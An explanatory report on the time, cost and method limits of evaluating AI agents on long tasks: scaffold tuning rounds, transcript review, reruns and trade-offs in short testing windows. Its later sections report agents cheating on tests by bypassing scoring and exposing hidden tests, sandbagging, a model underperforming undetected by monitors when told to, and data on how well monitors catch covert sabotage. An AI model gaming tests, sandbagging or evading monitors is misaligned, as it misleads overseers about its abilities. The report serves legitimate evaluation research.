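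Developers set rate limits, which cap the number of tokens an account can use each minute. These may be tight for an unreleased model if the developer has not yet assigned much hardware to it. Suppose each 20-hour run uses 27.2 million tokens, the average in SWE-Marathon. Then 200 simultaneous runs would need about 4.5 million tokens a minute. If the developer allowed one million, the evaluator could keep only about 44 runs going at once, and the whole set would take at least 91 hours. Renting more computers would not help. The limit would matter much less if the developer did not count text the scaffold resends.

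Each run also needs a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where the agent can run commands without affecting anything else. Desai and colleagues rented sandboxes from a cloud provider, each with one to eight virtual processors and 8 to 32 gigabytes of memory. Running 200 of the largest would take 1,600 virtual processors and 6.4 terabytes of memory. An evaluator can rent that much, but keeping so many sandboxes working is harder.

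GPUs are a tighter limit for tests of AI research. Only four of the 20 SWE-Marathon tasks needed a GPU, and each of those needed just one, but larger experiments need far more. METR (2026) gave each agent access to 32 H100 chips in a study of how well agents can speed up the training of a small language model. Running 50 such attempts at once would need 1,600 chips, and running 200 would need 6,400.

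Extra chips can also shorten a run. METR had previously given each agent eight H100s on one machine. With 32 chips and tools for running experiments in parallel, agents waited less and used up their budget for model calls about twice as fast. But an evaluator with a fixed number of chips has to choose between shorter runs and more runs at once.

### What the runs cost

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested whether agents can work for a requested length of time. It gave three agents 222 tasks and requested three different durations for each task, ranging from about a minute to 60 hours. The experiment took 3,442 attempts and about 1,700 agent-hours, an average of half an hour per attempt. Only four tasks had requests longer than 8.3 hours.

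The project cost about $93,000 at list prices, including preliminary studies and other experiments. Model access cost about $86,000, and rented hardware made up the rest. The researchers say the cost kept them from testing models from more developers.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also made only one run for each combination of agent, task and duration. With 222 tasks, this is a sensible way to measure averages. As they acknowledge, it is much weaker evidence about any single task, because they cannot separate the effect of asking for more time from ordinary variation between runs. Five runs per combination would have raised the list price of GPT-6 Astra's main runs from about $12,000 to $60,000.

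The requests to each agent added up to more than 600 hours, and Astra usually kept close to the requested time, so those figures put an hour of its work at a little under $20. By this rough estimate, model access alone would cost nearly $80,000 for the 4,000 run-hours in the earlier example. Prices vary widely, though, and the same requests cost about $3,000 with GPT-5.6 Sol, a quarter as much as with Astra.

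Research tasks can cost far more. In its speed-up study, METR spent up to $10,000 on a single five-day run, or about $83 an hour. GPU experiments made up roughly 70–90% of the cost of most runs, so cheaper tokens would have saved little. METR thinks its scaffold was probably inefficient, because agents had constant access to the GPUs and ran many experiments. At $10,000 a run, five trials on each of 40 such tasks would cost $2 million.

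METR did six of these runs, each with a different model. The task was to beat a record of 85.56 seconds from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Every model's best measured score improved during its run, but training times vary slightly even when the code stays the same. An agent that tries hundreds of versions and keeps the fastest will therefore sometimes keep one that was fast only by chance.

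METR therefore reran each apparently improved solution at least 40 times. The gains by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared. Opus 4.8's final solution was about 1.5% faster than the starting point, and GPT-5.5's was about 1% faster.

These checks were practical because each solution takes less than two minutes to train. They show how good the agents' solutions were, but METR would need more five-day runs to find out how well the same agents would do if they started again. METR measured the size of the speedup in each run, which provides more information than a pass or a fail and makes it possible to detect differences between models with fewer runs.

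Some evaluators don't pay list prices. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that METR receives computing credits from the major AI companies in exchange for helping to test their models, though it takes no money from them. Credits for model access would cover only a small part of a run like those in the speed-up study, because most of the cost was GPU time. Six trials of one such task would cost up to $60,000 and occupy 192 H100s for five days.

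## Improving the scaffold takes several rounds

With enough slots and money, an evaluator can do all the main runs at once, but those runs are of little use until the scaffold works. On long tasks, getting it to work can take up most of a testing window.

### One round, step by step

METR (2024) published guidelines that describe elicitation as a loop on a set of development tasks. One round goes roughly like this:

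1. Run the development tasks with the current scaffold.
2. Read the transcripts of the failed runs and find the mistake that mattered most in each.
3. Decide which failures come from the setup and which from the model.
4. Change the prompt, the tools or the context handling, which determines how much of the run's history the model sees at each step.
5. Run the tasks again, to see whether the fault has gone and what fails next.

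METR sorts failures into three groups. A spurious failure has a fix that would work on almost any task. For example, the scaffold may cut off part of the instructions, or the agent may submit an unchecked answer with most of its token budget left. A real failure, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, has no obvious fix. A "tradeoff" has a fix that helps on some tasks and hurts on others. An agent that checks every step may run out of tokens on one task, but telling it to check less may cause mistakes on another.

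Deciding whether a failure is spurious or real takes judgement. METR suggests that a failure is probably spurious if an attentive person with no special knowledge could spot and correct it, and if it keeps recurring in the same direction. METR called its guidelines informed guesses and had not yet tested whether this grouping is sound. An evaluator will overestimate the model by calling too many failures spurious, or underestimate it by calling too few spurious.

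Nobody can know in advance how many rounds a model will need. Under METR's rule, evaluators continue until they have eliminated every spurious failure on the development tasks. They must also have either dealt with all other major types of failure, or addressed the five most important causes and found new ones emerging.

The score is a poor guide to whether a change helped. With ten development tasks, three trials of each, and the within-task variance of 0.10 assumed earlier, the difference in score between two rounds has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so chance alone could easily move the score by 10 points or more. Transcripts are often a better guide. If the agent misread a tool's output in eight runs before the repair and in none afterwards, the repair probably worked, regardless of the score.

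### Why the rounds have to follow one another

One fault often hides another. If an agent crashes in the third hour, the evaluator cannot see what it would have done wrong in the tenth. A repair can also cause new failures, which the evaluator can find only by running the test again.

Suppose a development run takes 20 hours, and reading the results and repairing the scaffold takes about another day. A team that starts its runs on Monday evening gets the results on Tuesday afternoon, finishes its repairs on Wednesday evening and starts again. Four rounds take until Tuesday evening of the following week, even if the team works through the weekend. A one-week window would close during the fourth round, before the main runs began. A two-week window would leave six days for the main runs, the checks, any reruns and the report.

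More staff could shorten the reading and repair, but the four runs alone would still take more than three days. Published estimates of the total work are longer. METR's *Autonomy evals guide* says that a small, experienced team could "hopefully" complete this level of elicitation within a month. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) notes that Kwa and colleagues spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in their time-horizon study, and did less for the others.

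A team can save some time within a round by reading transcripts during the runs and stopping any run with a fatal fault. It can also test several repairs for the same fault in parallel. If it saves the state of the environment during a run, it can later resume from just before the fault. Resuming works well for a narrow repair, such as a corrected tool. But if the team has changed how the scaffold stores the agent's notes, the agent would have reached that point with different notes, so only a full run will show the effect.

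### What short development tasks miss

With two-hour development tasks, a team can run the agent, read the output and fix the scaffold in one working day, which allows up to seven rounds in a week. But a team that tests only on short tasks can miss faults that appear late in a long run. For instance, METR noticed that agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4o occasionally produced nonsense, especially in longer runs.

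Context handling is an obvious source of such faults. Suppose, as before, that each step takes 30 seconds and adds 500 tokens to the history, and that the scaffold starts to summarise at 500,000 tokens. A two-hour run has 240 steps and produces only 120,000 tokens. The first summary comes after 1,000 steps, more than eight hours into a run, so the team could do a week of daily rounds with two-hour runs without testing the summaries.

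The team could lower the limit to 50,000 tokens, so that the scaffold has to summarise during a short task. That would show whether summarising crashes the agent, but probably not whether a summary leaves out something the agent needs ten hours later. A sensible compromise is to do most rounds on short tasks and keep a few full-length runs going alongside.

### METR's evaluation of o1-preview

METR ran out of time for this work in 2024, when it evaluated o1-preview, the first OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. According to OpenAI (2024), METR received an early checkpoint on 26 August, the smaller o1-mini on 28 August and o1-preview on 3 September. It tested until 9 September, three days before OpenAI published its system card, the report that accompanies a release. METR had two weeks with some version of the model but only six days with o1-preview.

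In METR's basic scaffold, o1-preview did worse than models that were already public. It seemed better at writing code in a single step, making sensible plans and suggesting corrections, but it struggled to use tools and respond to the results of its commands. METR adapted the scaffold to these strengths so that the o1 models advised other models and the scaffold chose among several options at each step.

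This small amount of work raised the results substantially. The new o1-preview agents performed about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model on METR's tasks, did in the basic scaffold. The changes had smaller and mixed effects on other models, which suggests that the basic scaffold suited o1-preview unusually badly. The o1-preview agent also made some progress on two of seven difficult AI research tasks, somewhat less than the best public model, although API speed problems made the comparison imprecise.

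METR could not confidently set an upper bound on the models' abilities because their reasoning and planning seemed strong, a little scaffold work had already produced a large gain, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. METR judged that only a small proportion of the o1-preview agents' failures reflected fundamental limits of the model, though OpenAI's card gives no exact share. METR expected more computing during each run, or a little fine-tuning, to raise the scores further.

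A score that is still rising when the testing window closes is only a lower bound. Before treating it as close to the model's limit, an evaluator needs some evidence that further work would add little, such as two or three rounds with hardly any gain. METR's guidelines include a declaration by evaluators that they know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically, which METR could hardly have made about o1-preview.

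### How many failures are fixable

In its evaluation of GPT-4o, an older model without o1-preview's long reasoning, METR ran a simple agent ten times on each of 77 tasks. Trained annotators then identified the most important mistake in each of 152 failed runs. METR classified 78 of the failures (51%) as spurious, 68 (45%) as real and six (4%) as tradeoffs.

Bad reasoning was the most common mistake, at 28%. Flawed plans made up 16%, answers submitted too early 12%, bad code 10% and misread results 8%. The remaining quarter fell into 12 other types, so an evaluator who fixed the five most common types would probably keep finding rarer ones.

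To check whether "fixable" failures could be fixed, METR took ten failed runs in which the agent had jumped to an unsupported conclusion. Staff rewound each run to that point, had the model generate several possible next actions, and continued with the first one that did not repeat the mistake. They did this again whenever the mistake came back. Four of the ten runs then succeeded. Three of the other six failed because the agent repeated the same action until it ran out of tokens, a fault that the early mistake had hidden.

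If 40% of all the spurious failures had turned into successes, about a fifth of the failed runs would have succeeded, and an agent that scored 50% would have scored about 60%. This estimate is very rough because it is based on only ten runs, which METR chose from tasks where it expected spurious failures. METR's staff also did by hand what a scaffold would have to do automatically. A language model could probably do part of that job, since GPT-4 Turbo recognised the mistake in all 20 cases METR gave it. But every case contained a mistake, so the test did not measure how often the model would reject a sound step.

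METR also counts a failure as spurious if a small amount of extra training would remove it. An outside evaluator with only API access often can't do that training. The evaluator may recognize that a failure is fixable but have no way to fix it before the testing window closes.

### How much the scaffold matters now

The scaffold can still make a very large difference with models newer than GPT-4o and o1-preview. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games in which an agent must discover the rules by playing. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing context.

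The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The other harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories (compaction). The table gives the scores at four of the six reasoning-effort settings.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | With OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
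| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

An evaluator who used only the standard harness would have underestimated the model and wrongly concluded that it needed a lot of reasoning to do well. ARC Prize has a good reason to keep that harness, because it lets models from different companies play under the same conditions. But for a test of dangerous abilities, the higher score is the relevant one.

The better harness was also about 3.7 times as fast in total recorded time. A repair with the same effect would cut a 20-hour development run to about five and a half hours and shorten every later round too.

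OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes what amounts to one round of scaffold repair. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%, and in its transcripts it dwelled on each action and made little progress. OpenAI had found the cause of the low scores with an earlier model. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, which causes trouble only in long games. After OpenAI changed both settings, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

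OpenAI benefits from high scores on a public benchmark, but ARC Prize's own results with Astra support OpenAI's diagnosis. The case also shows that transcripts can mislead, because an agent that has lost its earlier reasoning looks much like one that cannot reason. ARC Prize staff reviewed 160 replays and reasoning traces for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from two models that each scored below 1%. OpenAI says it also saw a model that did not seem very bright, but it had the advantage of knowing that it had trained its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning.

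The gaps are smaller on more ordinary tasks, but still large enough to change a conclusion. Starace compared three scaffolds across five models on GAIA, a set of questions that require searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. On the harder questions, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's score by up to 28 percentage points and GPT-5.5's by about 6. The results did not support Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold.

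The 28-point gap excludes runs affected by a software fault in the connection to the model. When Starace counted those runs as failures, the gap was only 14 points, so the fault would have hidden half of the effect. Some of the 28 points may also come from differences in tools, because the simplest scaffold had a different set from the other two.

### Letting an agent edit the scaffold

If a language model could do the reading and repair, a round would take much less staff time. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, tested this on five strategy and simulation games from the EdgeBench benchmark. The agent had 12 hours to improve its solution, either with a fixed harness or with one that a second agent could revise after every three submissions or every two hours, whichever came first.

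Editing the harness raised the average score from 48.3 to 54.7 for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 for GPT-5.4. The gains were modest, varied between games, and came from only two runs per condition. Opus 4.8 rose from 44.3 to 61.3 on the dungeon game NetHack but fell from 88 to 86 on a battlefield tactics game.

The gains were much larger on ARC-AGI-3, where agents had a limit of 2,000 actions instead of 12 hours. Opus 4.8's score rose from 43.3 to 77.5, and GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 21.1 to 38.2. Opus 4.8 reached 59.3 when only its memory changed, and the rest of its gain came when it could also write its own skills and tools.

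Cutting rounds from two days to two hours would help a great deal, but these games suit the method unusually well because they give the agent detailed feedback throughout. A long research task may give it almost none until the end. The agents also adapted the harness to one game at a time, so they did not produce a general scaffold that an evaluator could use for the main runs.

### Reasons to expect fewer rounds

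Newer models may work well in a simple scaffold. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's general scaffolds with the coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised for their own models. Claude Code beat METR's simple scaffold for Opus 4.5 in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, and Codex beat METR's scaffold for GPT-5 in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. When METR quadrupled the token budget for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code, the time horizon barely changed.

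This is good evidence that an evaluator with a sound scaffold gains little from switching to a more elaborate one. The ARC-AGI-3 results are consistent with this, because METR compared scaffolds that all worked reasonably well, while the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness discarded information the model needed. Most of the value of extra rounds probably comes from finding faults like this.

METR's scaffolds also came out of earlier rounds of work. It originally developed Triframe, the scaffold it used for GPT-5, to work with o1-preview. In preliminary measurements, GPT-5 did better with Triframe and Opus 4.5 did better with the simpler scaffold, so an evaluator still has to try more than one. The scoring code for this comparison also needed repairs because it had rejected some correct answers that contained extra spaces or line breaks.

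A developer can save an evaluator several rounds by handing over a tuned harness, or at least by explaining which settings the model needs. OpenAI now advises anyone comparing its models to retain the models' reasoning and use compaction. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it relied partly on information from OpenAI about elicitation and the model's expected abilities. An evaluator can also tune a scaffold on an earlier model before the testing window opens.

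A developer's harness may still not suit the test. Companies build their coding tools mainly for people who check in on the work, and METR found that GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user to reply. Relying on the developer also makes the evaluation less independent. A low score on a dangerous ability may allow an earlier release, so the developer has less reason to look for the best harness than it does for a public benchmark. According to METR's guidelines, evaluators who do some elicitation themselves also make it harder for a developer to adjust a model so that it fails the particular tasks in the test.

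### Tuning the scaffold to the test

More rounds can also make a result worse, because each time an evaluator changes the scaffold in response to the same few tasks, the change may help only on those tasks.

Wang and colleagues let agents revise a harness using 45 of Terminal-Bench's tasks, chose the best version on another ten, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score across three models was 63.2% both before and after the revisions. When they revised and scored the harness on the same tasks, scores rose, but retrying could account for the whole gain. Models solved 67.6% of the tasks in one attempt with the original harness, and 79.0% in at least one of five attempts with successive revisions. With five attempts on the original harness, they solved 82.0%.

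These revisions were automatic and started from a minimal harness, on a benchmark where a simple setup already does well. An engineer who repairs a tool because its output is garbled is less likely to overfit than an agent that searches for whatever raises the score. But engineers under time pressure also keep changes because the score went up, and with 30 development runs, a rise of several points may be due to chance.

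Keeping the development tasks out of the final result, as METR does, guards against overfitting but leaves fewer tasks for the final score, which is a problem when long tasks are scarce. With 40 tasks, five trials each and the variances assumed earlier, setting aside ten tasks for development raises the standard error of the final score from 0.065 to 0.075. METR treats a development score far above the test score as a warning sign, and recommends that evaluators then also test a less tuned scaffold. Evaluators who have kept an early version of the scaffold can run it alongside the final one.

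## Checking transcripts and running tests again

Some of the scores from the main runs will be wrong. One agent may have failed because its server crashed, and another may have passed by exploiting a fault in the test. A person or a program has to read the transcripts to find these errors, and correcting them often means repeating the runs. Reading transcripts and repeating runs both take more time as tasks get longer.

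### What can be wrong with a score

Crashes are the simplest fault. Desai and colleagues examined 746 failed runs from SWE-Marathon, and in 141 (19%) the software had broken down before the agent took a step. These runs are easy to spot because the transcript is empty. A crash in the fifteenth hour wastes far more time and is harder to recognise, since the agent may carry on in a damaged environment. The researchers set aside another 79 failures because the transcripts did not show clearly enough what had gone wrong.

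Scoring programs sometimes reject correct answers and accept poor ones. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes an agent whose code for real software tasks often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed human review.

A model may also refuse a task. Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, and a cybersecurity test can look like one. A refusal gets the same score as a failure, even if the model could do the task for someone who got past its safeguards.

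Cheating makes a model look stronger than it is, while sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose, makes it look weaker. Sandbagging is probably the hardest fault to find. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that a model's actions alone would not show conclusively whether it had failed on purpose. Reviewers therefore want to read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts, but outside evaluators can only do that if the developer shares it. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, could read Astra's reasoning but not GPT-5.6 Sol's, so it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5.

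### Why longer runs need more checking

Desai and colleagues report a median of 2,347 steps for SWE-Marathon, against 187 for SWE-bench, an older set of software repair tasks. At five seconds per step, a person would need 16 minutes to read the shorter transcript and more than three hours to read the longer one. Reading 200 of the longer transcripts at that speed would take about 650 hours, or 16 weeks of one person's work.

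Longer runs are also more likely to break. If the infrastructure had a 1% chance of failing in any hour, failures would ruin 2% of two-hour runs, 18% of 20-hour runs and 38% of 48-hour runs.

An agent with more time can also look harder for weaknesses in the test. The amount of cheating reviewers will have to examine varies by model, which makes it hard to plan for. In SWE-Marathon, GPT-5.5 submitted work that deliberately bypassed the scoring in 52 of its 200 runs (26%), while Claude Opus 4.7 did so in one run (0.5%).

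### Automated review and its errors

Evaluators now have another language model, often called a monitor, read most of the transcripts. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) argued that people could not keep up with thousands of lines of complex code, and found that a second model could flag misbehaviour by reading the first model's reasoning. A monitor can read 200 transcripts in parallel, so the reading no longer takes weeks.

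Desai and colleagues had a model read every SWE-Marathon transcript, along with the scoring program's output, and give each run a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score of 0.3, which 13.8% of runs reached, meant that the agent had taken at least one step towards cheating. A score of 0.85, which 132 runs reached, meant that the submitted work contained a deliberate bypass. The benchmark's defences stopped all 132 from passing.

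That is a good record for the defences, but it covers only the cheating that somebody found. If an agent's cheating got past both the monitor and the scoring program, the run would look like an honest success. The researchers call their rates lower bounds and have not measured how much cheating the monitor missed.

Measuring how well reviewers detect sabotage requires transcripts already known to be sabotaged or harmless. Scale AI's *Detecting and Evaluating Agent Sabotage* describes such a test, in which agents did an ordinary task while secretly pursuing a harmful one. The best monitor scored 0.87 on AUC, the chance that a reviewer rates a random sabotaged run as more suspicious than a random harmless one. Guessing would score 0.5. People scored 0.65, after spending an average of 103 minutes on each transcript.

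The monitor could have caught most of the sabotage only by also flagging more than one in five harmless actions. Suppose an evaluation has 200 runs, 20 of them dishonest, and the monitor flags 18 of those 20 and a fifth of the honest runs. People would then have to check 54 transcripts, which would take more than 90 hours at 103 minutes each.

These results come from 2025 models, and both monitors and agents have improved since then. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a similar experiment with hidden side tasks, in which detection depended on how strong the monitor was relative to the agent. Before a release, the model under test may be stronger than any other model the evaluator can use to check it. But cheating on a test is often more blatant than sabotage an agent is trying to hide, so monitors probably catch more of it than these figures suggest.

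METR used automated review of GPT-5's reasoning to help decide that deliberate underperformance was unlikely. The same review found many cases of cheating. This method may work less well on newer models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra writes shorter and less informative reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and, when told to, can underperform without being caught by monitors built to detect it. The tests don't show that Astra does this without instructions, but a review that finds nothing suspicious in its reasoning is weaker evidence of honest effort than it would be for a model that could not hide underperformance.

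Monitors also need checking. In one of OpenAI's tests, a monitor judged from Astra's reasoning whether the model had followed a rule about asking for confirmation. OpenAI's staff read the cases that the monitor seemed to have missed and found that most came from faults in the evaluation. Sometimes the user had given approval in a later message that the monitor could not see, or the monitor and the scoring program differed on which action needed approval.

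People therefore still have to decide what a flagged run means. An unusual shortcut may be cheating or a clever solution, depending on what the instructions allowed. A failure may be due to the agent or to an ambiguous task. While building SWE-Marathon, Desai and colleagues typically ran each candidate task three times, and reviewers read the logs to distinguish these cases.

### The evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

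METR's (2026) evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June, shows how much can depend on these decisions. METR had better access than many outside evaluators get. OpenAI provided the final checkpoint, so later training could not make the results out of date. It also provided a "railfree" version, presumably one with fewer built-in refusals. METR could read the model's raw chain of thought, and OpenAI supplied updated answers to a risk questionnaire and a guide to setting up its Codex harness.

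METR ran the model on Time Horizon 1.1 and detected more cheating than it had with any other public model on the same scaffold. The model exposed hidden tests and found an expected answer it was not supposed to see. METR did not publish the cheating rate, but it published three time horizons, each counting the runs with cheating differently.

| Runs with cheating count as | Time horizon | 95% interval |
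|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (METR leaves them out) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

Counting cheating as failure treats the agent as if it could not have done the task honestly, but an agent that could solve a task may still take a shortcut. If this happened often, the 11.3-hour figure is too low. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that this figure would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

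Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. The resulting figure is also about nine times the length of the longest task in the suite, so it depends on extending the fitted curve far beyond the data.

Excluding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. Excluding runs can also bias the result, because if an agent cheats mainly when it is stuck, the runs that remain are mostly those that went well.

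METR did not regard any of the three figures as robust, and more runs of the same kind would not have changed that. Suppose an agent cheats in half of its runs on a long task and solves it honestly in 60% of the others. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if the evaluator excludes the runs with cheating, and 80% if cheating counts as success. With 600 runs instead of six, the evaluator would know each rate more precisely but would still have to choose which one to use.

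To learn whether the model could do the tasks honestly, an evaluator would have to remove the opportunity or temptation to cheat and then run the tasks again. METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the wording of a task affect how often models cheat. SWE-Marathon offers some support for this. Among the GPT-5.5 failures that Desai and colleagues classified, cheating occurred in 57% of those with the Terminus 2 scaffold and 24% of those with Codex, although the first figure comes from only 42 failures. But each change takes time, and a model that is good at finding loopholes may find another one in the revised task.

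After METR's runs and review, its estimate still ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, so it had to base its conclusion about the model partly on test scores from OpenAI. OpenAI also had the legal right to block any conclusions based on non-public information, but METR says that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions.

METR was somewhat reassured by how openly Sol misbehaved, because OpenAI had itself detected and reported similar behaviour. METR would worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, since it might have learned to avoid detection. Transformer points to a similar problem in Apollo Research's results. Sol mentioned far less often than GPT-5.5 that it was being tested, which could mean that it recognised tests less often or that it recognised them without mentioning it. If little cheating were detected in a model, METR's range of estimates would be narrower,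 but METR would still need reason to think it had found most of the cheating.

### What has to run again

How many runs an evaluator has to repeat depends on what failed or changed. After a crash, it repeats only the run that crashed. If it repairs a task, it has to repeat every run on that task, including those that passed. If it changes the scaffold during the main runs, or the developer supplies a new checkpoint, the earlier results come from a different agent, and a strict evaluator would start again.

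The table shows what this costs for the earlier example of 40 tasks with five trials each, 20 hours a run and 50 slots.

| Reason for running again | Runs | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| One repaired task | 5 | 20 hours |
| 15% of all runs are invalid | 30 | 20 hours |
| One trial of every task on a new checkpoint | 40 | 20 hours |
| Everything, after a new scaffold or checkpoint | 200 | 80 hours |

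Even a small number of faults adds almost a day, and somebody then has to review the new transcripts.

In the earlier schedule for a two-week window, four rounds of work on the scaffold left six days for everything else. The 200 main runs take 80 hours. If the first review takes a day, the 30 reruns take 20 hours and the second review takes half a day, the total is about five days and 16 hours, which leaves eight hours to write the report. If 15% of the reruns are also invalid, four or five runs need a third attempt, which takes another 20 hours, and the evaluator misses the deadline.

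Instant, perfectly reliable automated review would cut the same work to 100 hours, or a little over four days, and save the evaluator a day and a half. Evaluators can already save some of this time, because a monitor can check each run as it finishes and software can restart a crashed run at once. But no monitor can shorten the reruns. Evaluators would also save the full day and a half only if nobody needed to check the monitor's decisions, and the evidence on false alarms and missed cases doesn't support that yet.

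An evaluator in a hurry may also be less careful about reruns. People tend to look for faults in failed runs and accept the successful ones. If an agent succeeds half the time and the evaluator gives every failed run one more try, the measured success rate rises to 75% though the agent is no better. A fair evaluator decides what makes a run valid before looking at the results, then applies that test to every run, whatever its score.

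A new checkpoint causes the largest loss, and evaluators will often have time only for a spot check. Running each of the 40 tasks once takes 20 hours. Assuming a within-task variance of 0.10, as before, the spot check's result could differ from that of the original 200 runs by up to about 11 percentage points through chance alone. The check would therefore detect a large change in the model's ability but could easily miss a moderate one.

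In a shorter window, even one set of reruns may not fit. OpenAI gave Apollo Research three days with a nearly final version of GPT-6 Astra, two of them with high-throughput access. One set of 20-hour runs, a day of review and one set of reruns would have taken 64 of those 72 hours. Apollo's runs must have been much shorter, since it ran a single scenario 10,000 times.

Some faults are found only after the release. OpenAI published Astra's system card on 3 September 2026 and corrected its HealthBench scores on 22 September because it had set up the test wrongly. HealthBench, which tests answers to health questions, is quick to run again. If an evaluator found the same kind of mistake in the example suite, replacing the results would take 80 hours on 50 slots, and the evaluator might no longer have access to the checkpoint it had tested.

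## Deciding what to cut

The example suite of 40 tasks, with five 20-hour trials of each, barely fits into a two-week window. An evaluator with one week has to drop the longest tasks, run fewer tasks or trials, allow less time or fewer tokens per run, or do fewer rounds of work on the scaffold.

A cut can add noise, bias or both. Noise is as likely to make a model look too strong as too weak, and the evaluator can calculate its size and report it as a margin of error. Bias pushes the result in one direction, and the margin of error doesn't include it, so a badly biased result can look precise. In tests for dangerous abilities, a bias that makes the model look weaker is usually worse, because the developer may release the model without the safeguards it needs.

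### What each cut does

| Cut | What it saves | Effect on the result | Signs of damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest tasks | The most hours per run | The average score is too high and the time horizon loses its upper limit | The model passes most of the longest remaining tasks |
| Number of tasks | Runs and review | Noise, plus bias if the evaluator drops particular kinds of task | One or two tasks can change the conclusion |
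| Trials per task | Runs and review | A little noise in the average, and the model's best work looks too weak | Single results that nobody can tell from luck |
| Time or tokens per run | Hours per run | Scores are too low | Timeouts, or scores that rise when the limit does |
| Scaffold rounds | Days before the main runs | Scores are too low by an unknown amount | Fixable faults in the failed runs |

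A few of the longest tasks can delay all the others. If the main runs have two days, a 45-hour run takes a slot that could have held two 20-hour runs. But dropping the longest tasks usually raises the average score, because agents usually do worst on them. A model that passes 60% of its runs on 30 shorter tasks and 20% on ten long ones averages 50%, which rises to 60% if the evaluator leaves out the long ones. Without them, the estimated time horizon could rise or fall, but it would have no firm upper limit, as with METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6.

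An evaluator in a hurry will probably drop the tasks that are awkward to set up or need scarce GPUs. Those may be the tasks that best test AI research, so dropping them could bias the result, whereas dropping tasks at random would only add noise.

Cutting trials harms an average score the least. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) ran 14 models eight times on each of 26 long engineering tasks. Including the variation between trials changed its margins of error by at most 0.3 percentage points, because scores varied far more from task to task. But with fewer trials, an evaluator is less likely to see the best a model can do. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 54.6%, but its best run on each task averaged 68.3%. On a task to design an electric aircraft, only one of the 112 runs reached the top score. It was one of Fable 5.2's eight, so an evaluator who had made only two of those eight runs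 would have had a one in four chance of seeing it.

Cutting scaffold work can do the most harm, and the evaluator cannot calculate how much. In *ProgramGym* (2026), which tests agents on rebuilding existing programs, a purpose-built scaffold raised the share of tests that one Qwen model passed from 34.9% to 55.7%. That scaffold was a new design, so skipping one round of repairs to an existing scaffold would probably lower the score by less. Still, the 21-point gap is more than twice the standard error of any plan considered below, and extra runs with the weaker scaffold would not have revealed it.

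### Seven days and 28 days

The table gives one plan for a one-week window and another for a four-week window. Both plans assume 50 slots and 20-hour runs.

| Work | Seven-day plan | 28-day plan |
|---|---|---|
| Connect and smoke-test | 1 day | 1 day |
| Improve the scaffold | 2 days (one round) | 8 days (four rounds) |
| Main runs | 2 days | 4 days |
| Check transcripts | 1 day | 3 days |
| Rerun invalid runs and check them | – | 2 days |
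| Repeat the main runs on a newer checkpoint and check them | – | 7 days |
| Report | 1 day | 3 days |

The seven-day plan allows 48 hours for the main runs. That is enough for two waves of 20-hour runs, or 100 runs instead of the 200 the evaluator wanted. The evaluator could still get 200 by capping each run at ten hours, since four waves would then fit. The next table uses the variance formula and the variances assumed earlier.

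| Main runs | Total runs | Standard error | Bias from the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 tasks, two trials | 80 | 0.071 | None in the average |
| 20 tasks, five trials | 100 | 0.092 | None if the choice of tasks is random |
| 40 tasks, five trials, ten-hour cap | 200 | 0.065 | Scores too low |
| 40 tasks, five trials, no cap (28-day plan) | 200 | 0.065 | None |

If runs keep their full length, 40 tasks with two trials is the better choice for a one-week window. It also leaves 20 slots free in the second wave. The seven-day plan has no time for reruns after the checks, so the evaluator should probably use those slots to replace runs that crashed in the first wave.

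The scaffold work is the weakest part of the seven-day plan. With only one round, the final repair isn't tested at full length until the main runs. The two waves take 40 of the 48 hours, leaving eight spare. If the repair has broken something and the fault appears within eight hours, the evaluator can restart the first wave and still finish. A fault that appears in the fifteenth hour will spoil a whole wave.

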